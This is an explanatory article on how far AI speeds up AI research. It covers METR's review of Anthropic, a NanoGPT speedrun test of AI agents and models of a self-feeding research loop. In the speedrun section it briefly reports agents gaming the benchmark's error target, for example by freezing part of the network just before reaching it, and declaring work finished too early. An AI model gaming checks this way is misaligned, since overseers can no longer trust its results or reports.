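Readers therefore have to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. An outside check was still valuable. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

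METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no serious limit in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments, but its view changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Even without such a limit, some input still constrains Anthropic's speed at the margin, and a richer lab could go faster by buying more of it.

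### What $10,000 of AI research buys

METR put a price on AI research labour in July 2026. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

Two of the most active contestants told METR that six of their improvements, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 140 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI model's estimates for the other entries, corrected to match what contestants reported, gave about 16 hours per 1%. METR valued the work at $150 an hour and rounded the price of a 1% improvement to $2,500. The price stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

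This may well be too low, because it leaves out general reading and thinking, which one contestant estimated at about 500 hours over a year. The contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips for all their entries. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That is more plausible for a model that trains in two minutes than for one that takes three months.

METR then had six AI models try to improve on the training-speed record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100s for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the runs. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively. At the price METR puts on human research labour, people would have made it about 4% faster for the same money.

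Agents still beat people on small budgets, because they find some improvements quickly. METR calls the budget at which the two achieve equal gains the expenditure horizon. Below it an agent is the better buy, and above it a person is. The result depends heavily on what human work costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
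| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

How the agents' returns change with spending matters more for a rich lab than their exact horizon. Each doubling of an agent's budget brought roughly the same gain, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 added only about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent quickly picks those within its reach and a second agent of the same kind can't reach any higher. A lab with unlimited money could run as many of these agents as the available chips allow, but it would need a better model to make the gains they can't.

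This also helps explain why agents look much stronger in other tests. According to Winsome Marketing, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a research optimisation task at Anthropic, where a skilled person gets about a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours. Such a task probably has many easy gains left, whereas people had already put an estimated 1,650 hours into the speedrun.

The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the best two agents' ideas good enough to accept. The accepted ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected ideas exploited the exact error target, for example by freezing part of the network just before the model reached it. The maintainer called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes of settings.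 But the maintainer admired one of its improvements, a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own training logs.

The study probably understates what AI labour is worth to a lab now. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, and METR tested agents working alone, while labs mostly use them to help people. METR also thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A more economical set-up would lower that share, but METR expects that it would hardly improve the agents' best results.

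### What still needs people

Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but saw early signs that this might change soon. Anthropic had said in April 2026 that the gains were concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. Around that time, 4 of 18 people surveyed at the company thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

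Judgement here means choosing which question to study, which result to believe and when to give up. The agents in the speedrun showed weaknesses in all three. METR found that they were generally not very ambitious and soon turned to adjusting settings, while people more often changed the model's design or the system that ran it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 mistook random noise for progress. Agents also often declared the job finished before trying very hard, so METR's software had to prompt them to continue.

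One contest can't prove that AI has poor judgement in all research, but it does suggest where poor judgement would matter most. Poor judgement does much more harm when a test needs a large share of a lab's chips for a month than when tests need so little compute that the lab can try the bad ideas too.

The evidence on open-ended work is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues review one study in which people rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. Anthropic reports that Claude completed an open-ended safety project in April, proposing hypotheses and running experiments without instructions at each step. One success doesn't show how often agents can do this, but it makes it hard to argue that they are incapable of open-ended research.

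METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to work that a computer or an answer key can check. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, though it also saw signs that the index sometimes understates real-world gains. The view that AI lags on open-ended work fits what Anthropic said in April about research judgement, but nobody has measured changes in that gap as carefully as METR measured progress on well-specified tasks.

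### When the loop would feed itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even when the lab adds no people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Replacing every human researcher with AI would not be enough to guarantee it, because good ideas also get harder to find. The condition is:

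return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better methods on capability > 1

By their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 7 points on the Epoch index. With a return to research of about 1, the lab then needs three times the research effort to triple efficiency again in the same time. The 7-point gain must therefore triple research effort by itself, so each point must add about 15%.

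Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has added about 9% to research effort since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points multiply research effort by only 1.9. To keep the pace, the lab also has to buy enough chips and hire enough people to multiply its other research inputs by about 1.6.

Even a loop too weak to sustain itself increases the progress that money buys. In the same model, if each point keeps adding 9% and training runs stay the same size, 10% annual growth in the lab's purchases of research inputs eventually leads to algorithmic efficiency growing by about 24% a year, compared with 10% without the loop. Cunningham and colleagues call the 9% a rough calculation and think the true figure has been rising. They published the calculation in September 2026, before METR's assessment.

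Tadepalli reaches a less clear verdict by separating progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above 1 on both.

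Recent trends give a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both pass, but efficiency only barely. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both passed in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was weaker in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove almost half of the uncertainty, and the labs could publish better data on that rate.

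Human judgement could stop the loop if AI never learned some part of research. Even unlimited AI labour can then raise research effort only to a ceiling:

ceiling = (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks left to people | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 35 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 2,200 times |

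Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. Even at a σ of 0, leaving a tenth of the tasks to people would allow ten times the research effort that the same researchers could manage without AI, because they would spend all their time on the tasks that AI can't do. The loop could therefore speed progress up a great deal before the need for human judgement stopped it, though Trammell's limit on how much research a lab can usefully do in parallel might stop it earlier.

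Tadepalli expects the human share to shrink quickly, because each doubling of the task length that models can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This assumes that a model can do every research task below a certain length and none above it, which may not hold for tasks that need judgement. A person can sometimes choose the next experiment in minutes, but METR's agents, which had up to five days, mostly chose small changes to settings. If judgement is hard for AI for reasons other than task length, the length of task that models can handle is a poor guide to how soon people will become unnecessary.

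Compute could also stop the loop, but Tadepalli's calculation includes only the chips that run AI researchers. More AI researchers will need more experiments, and METR's agents needed far more compute for experiments than for running the agents themselves. A lab with a fixed stock of chips has to take the compute for those experiments from its training runs, its customers or the agents. If experiments must also grow with the largest training runs, extra AI researchers will soon spend most of their time waiting for compute. The best evidence against an early stop is METR's finding that experiment compute was not a serious limit for the coming year, but Anthropic removed the supporting details.

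Cunningham and colleagues also expect some accelerations to be short. AI probably helps most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and some of these have limited room for improvement. If a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, no amount of AI labour can more than double its speed. Progress would then slow until AI became useful for the harder parts as well.

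A strong loop might also produce something narrower than AGI. The loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, and that work consists largely of tasks with clear scores. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in such narrow skills could accelerate while progress in broader ones did not, for example because data on the broader work is scarce. A lab in that position could keep making its training cheaper and still have a model that can't run a hospital department. It would have to pay for the missing skills another way, for example by hiring professionals to write practice tasks, which they would do at human speed.
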